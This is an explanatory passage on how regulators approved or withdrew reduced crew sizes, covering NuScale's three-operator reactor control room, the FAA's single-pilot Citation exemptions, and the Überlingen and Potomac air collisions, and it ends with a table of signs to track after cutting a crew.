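The American company NuScale Power designs small reactors, or modules, that share a control room. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wrote its rules for large reactors and required an operator at the controls for each fuelled unit, or up to 12 people for 12 modules. In 2015 NuScale proposed a crew of six for the whole plant, and the NRC's *NuScale Small Modular Reactor Design Certification* (2023) is based on that number. However, the NRC's staff had already accepted a crew of three operators, two of them with a senior licence, in May 2021. NuScale (2021) contains the company's case for the smaller crew and the staff's evaluation of it.

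NuScale began with a task analysis. It wanted to cut the number of operators and remove the shift technical advisor, an engineer whom the NRC had required at every plant after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The advisor helps the supervisor understand abnormal events and, under the original guidance, has no duties at the controls. NuScale's final list had 27 tasks for the advisor. Eight concerned the emergency plan, for which the crew would have outside help, and two were notifications that could wait. The control room supervisor already shared the other 17, which were oversight tasks, so NuScale reasoned that giving them to the supervisor alone would add no significant workload.

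When two people have the same oversight task, one may be checking the other. Removing the duplicate task is correct as far as workload goes, but it can also remove a cross-check.

The simulator trials came in two rounds. In 2016, two six-person crews each went through three difficult scenarios. In 2019, two three-person crews did the same with new scenarios, which included automation failures and trouble in several modules at once. Only three of the 20 events had come up in the crews' training. One scenario led to core damage whatever the operators did.

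Both three-person crews completed every time-limited task with time to spare. The only unfinished task in the six runs was an administrative one with no deadline. Average workload per position ranged from 10 to 28 on a 100-point scale. The highest single score was 80, for frustration, from a supervisor in the unwinnable scenario. Scores on questions about the state of the plant averaged 97%.

NuScale also gave the crews of three the scenarios from 2016, the closest it came to a baseline. Workload and timing were similar to those of the crews of six, and the average score on the state of the plant was 93% both times. The crews of three could have looked up the scenarios beforehand, though the NRC's staff thought it unlikely that they had.

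Six successful runs by two crews would be weak evidence for an airliner, but they were enough here largely because the reactor needs little from its operators. The NRC's *Elimination of the Shift Technical Advisor for the NuScale Design* (2021) explains that automatic systems keep each module safe for at least 72 hours without operator action in every accident the design must withstand. Only two human actions were important to the risk, both in much less likely accidents, and one operator could do either from the control room. The trial therefore had to show that three people could keep up with the work, not that they would almost never make a mistake.

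The trial should have tested the loss of an operator but did not. All three operators were in the control room throughout, although the plan lets one of them be elsewhere on the site and lets the crew fall below three for up to two hours after an unexpected absence. The NRC's staff asked about this and accepted the answer that the remaining two could do everything necessary. That argument is reasonable for this plant, but a run with one operator missing would have tested it with little extra effort.

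The approval applies only under certain conditions:

- The safety analysis relies on no operator action in the accidents that the design must withstand, and on only two simple ones in rarer accidents.
- The control room keeps the main features tested, including alarms that link directly to the right procedure.
- Other people direct refuelling, handle calls to outside agencies in an emergency and serve as the fire brigade.
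- Operators train in the relevant physics and engineering, and in limiting damage to a reactor core.

A company that changes the assumptions about who does what has to assess the effect on workload before it can use the staffing plan. It also still needs an exemption from the staffing rules. These conditions are probably the most useful part of the case for other industries, because they tie the number of operators to the reasons for it. If a later version of the reactor needs the operators to do more, the approval lapses without anyone having to prove that three are too few.

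NuScale has since designed a plant with at most six, more powerful modules. In the NRC's *Human Factors Engineering*, the staff accepted the earlier tests as a basis for three operators at the new plant too, since fewer modules mean less work. They also considered whether operators with too little to do might stop noticing changes. They were satisfied because one operator's main job is to monitor the plant, alarms signal changes, and no action is urgent. This was again a judgement about the design, because the tests had concentrated on high workload.

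### What the reviewers still wanted

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), an expert panel, reviews such decisions for the NRC. Its *NuScale Topical Report* (2021) supports the crew of three but recommends adding an independent engineer during the first plant's startup, until the operators have experience with several modules. The committee also worried that operators would trust the computer displays too much, so it asked for drills in which the displays fail partially and confusingly, as well as drills in which they go dark.

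One member, Bley, wanted to keep the approval from becoming a general precedent. In *Perspective on an Independent Shift Technical Advisor*, he accepted the decision for NuScale because an operator can simply shut down a troublesome module and leave it to cool. But he pointed out that the staff had not addressed independent observation, although they had addressed the advisor's workload and education.

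Bley cited an experiment at the Halden Project, a reactor research programme, that tried the advisor in three locations. When the advisor shared the supervisor's desk or sat at the next one, the researchers saw groupthink, in which people settle on a shared view and stop looking for evidence against it. They didn't see it when he sat in a separate room with displays. As in the valve checks, distance made the check more independent, but the people who would benefit from it didn't want it. The crews preferred to have the advisor beside them, where the supervisor often used him as an extra operator.

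According to Bley, the NRC's staff gave this result little weight because the groupthink had done no harm in the experiment, but he called the lack of harm luck. With so few runs, the lack of harm shows little, whereas the researchers could observe the groupthink directly.

More proposals like NuScale's are likely. Under the NRC's *Interim Staff Guidance Augmenting NUREG-1791* (2026), companies using a new set of licensing rules propose their own minimum crew instead of starting from a fixed number. They must also explain how operators will reach an engineer when procedures and training don't cover a problem, and how long the engineer will take to respond.

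### Forty years of exemptions for older Citations

An approval can also last for decades while its conditions weaken. In 1984 the FAA first allowed pilots to fly certain Cessna Citation business jets alone, although it had certified those models for two pilots. It ended the practice in September 2026, and its *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026) explains why.

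Training companies came to hold most of the exemptions. They trained and checked a pilot, signed the pilot's logbook and had no further involvement. If a company lost its exemption, its former customers might not find out and could keep flying alone. The FAA began a closer review in 2024, after discovering that some companies were training pilots under another company's exemption. It found incomplete records, falsified records of pilots' checks, and flight training done in a ground device, which broke the conditions. Of the 14 holders that were training providers under Part 61 of the FAA's rules, 13 lost their exemptions or failed to get an extension because they had broken the conditions or had not answered the agency's questions.

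The FAA also looked at 18 years of accidents. On single-pilot flights, older Citations that needed an exemption to fly with one pilot had about twice the accident rate of Citations certified for one pilot. Because every flight in the comparison had only one pilot, it doesn't show how a second pilot affects the risk. The two groups differ in their aircraft and probably in their pilots' training, and the comparison can't separate these causes.

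The rate is also per aircraft, not per hour flown. The older jets' accident rate per hour would be four times that of the others if each flew half as many hours, and equal if each flew twice as many. Assessing the effect of crew size requires comparing accident rates, per flight or per hour, with one and two pilots in the same older models.

The FAA had hoped to learn more. When it granted the first exemption, it said data from the flights would help it decide whether to change the general rule. It also noted that no data specifically showed two pilots in the larger Citations to be safer than one pilot in the smaller ones, a comparison that again involved different aircraft. A regulator that grants an exemption partly to gather evidence should require the holder to report hours flown, crew size and incidents.

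Ryan (2026), in *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions*, reports that the National Business Aviation Association objected to the lack of warning, and that the owners' group Citation Jet Pilots filed freedom-of-information requests for the data. The requests seem fair, because the accident rates depend heavily on the choice of denominator. The FAA's other reason, falsified checks, would justify action even if the rates were equal.

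*Bedford Open to New Citation Single-Pilot Path* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in October the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, said he was open to a new route to single-pilot Citation flights that combined extra training with approved modifications to the aircraft. Any proposal would have to show an equivalent level of safety. Bedford did not announce a policy change or a timetable, and the owners' request for a pause in the meantime was still outstanding.

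### Two people on the roster and one at the controls

A crew can shrink without anyone proposing a smaller one, as happened in air traffic control in Zurich. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a DHL cargo jet collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Zurich controllers were responsible for both aircraft. Two were on duty, but one had gone to rest, and German investigators found that managers had tolerated this practice on quiet nights for years.

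The remaining controller was covering two workstations and was busy with a late arrival at another airport. Technicians were working on the equipment that night, so the visual conflict warning was unavailable and the main telephone link to neighbouring centres was off. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger but couldn't get through to Zurich. Forty-three seconds before the collision, the Zurich controller told the airliner to descend. The airliner's collision-avoidance system advised a climb, but the crew followed the controller's instruction while the cargo jet was also descending.

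The roster met the requirement for two people, but the second controller was a reserve who didn't know he was needed, like the sleeping pilot in eMCO. The crew was also at its smallest when two other safeguards were missing.

On 29 January 2025, an airliner approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington collided with an Army helicopter, killing all 64 people on the airliner and the three on the helicopter, according to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River*. The NTSB (2026) found that one controller was working both of the tower's separate positions for local traffic and helicopters. AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report* adds that the positions were combined during a busy period.

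The NTSB named the high workload of the combined positions among the causes because that workload led the tower team to lose track of the situation. It also blamed the placement of the helicopter route, heavy reliance on pilots to see and avoid each other, and the helicopter crew's failure to do so. A separate helicopter controller might have prevented the collision, but the evidence doesn't show that one would have.

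The NTSB considered the tower adequately staffed, according to the local broadcaster KION, but a controller told investigators of feeling "overwhelmed". Both can be true, because staffing is the number of people available, while workload depends on how many of them are at a position. Hiring more controllers would not by itself have separated the two jobs.

Somebody who knows the traffic has to decide during the shift whether to combine or separate positions. The NTSB's *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (2026) reports that the tower's procedures gave supervisors no tool for recognising and weighing risks as they arose, and it proposes that the FAA provide one. Even a short list of questions would help. Before combining two positions, and every half hour afterwards, a supervisor could ask how much traffic is coming, which equipment is out of service and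 how long the controller has gone without a break. At Überlingen, the equipment outages alone were reason enough to call the second controller back.

### Signs to track

An operator should start collecting data several months before it cuts the crew, so that it has something to compare the new figures with. Four kinds of record would have been useful in the cases above.

| Sign | What to record | How the record can mislead |
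|---|---|---|
| Combined roles | Hours in which one person covered two positions, with the traffic and any equipment out of service | The roster shows everyone present |
| Missed breaks | Breaks skipped or cut short, and the longest time at a position | People may log breaks that they didn't take |
| Alarm response | The slowest 5% of responses, and alarms that nobody answered | A quick press may silence an alarm that nobody read |
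| Planted faults | The share found and the time taken, by shift and by experience | People may learn to recognise the planted ones |

Combined roles and missed breaks tend to be the earliest signs that a crew is short, appearing before anyone makes a serious mistake. They are also the easiest to dismiss when each night is considered on its own. A supervisor who combines two positions on a quiet evening is probably right to do so, and only the monthly total shows that combining them has become the normal arrangement.

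Planted faults come closest to measuring how well the crew catches real ones. They have to be harmless, for example a false reading on a display that a test supervisor can correct at once, and the operator has to decide beforehand how many misses will trigger an investigation. Suppose an operator plants 20 faults a month and the crew normally finds 90% of them, missing two on average. If the operator investigates every month with five or more misses, chance alone will trigger an investigation about once in two years. If detection fell to 70%, the same rule would trigger one in about three of every four months. With only five planted faults a month, the operator would need much longer to tell a real decline from bad luck.

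Someone must also be required to act on the results. AVweb reports that before the Washington collision, the FAA had data and repeated warnings about the growing risk and did not act on them. An operator can write into the approval that the earlier crew returns after a set number of misses, or of hours with combined roles, and stays until someone has found the cause. For this to work, the operator must keep enough trained staff throughout the trial period to bring the earlier crew back. The US Navy restored positions after its crew cuts but often left them empty.
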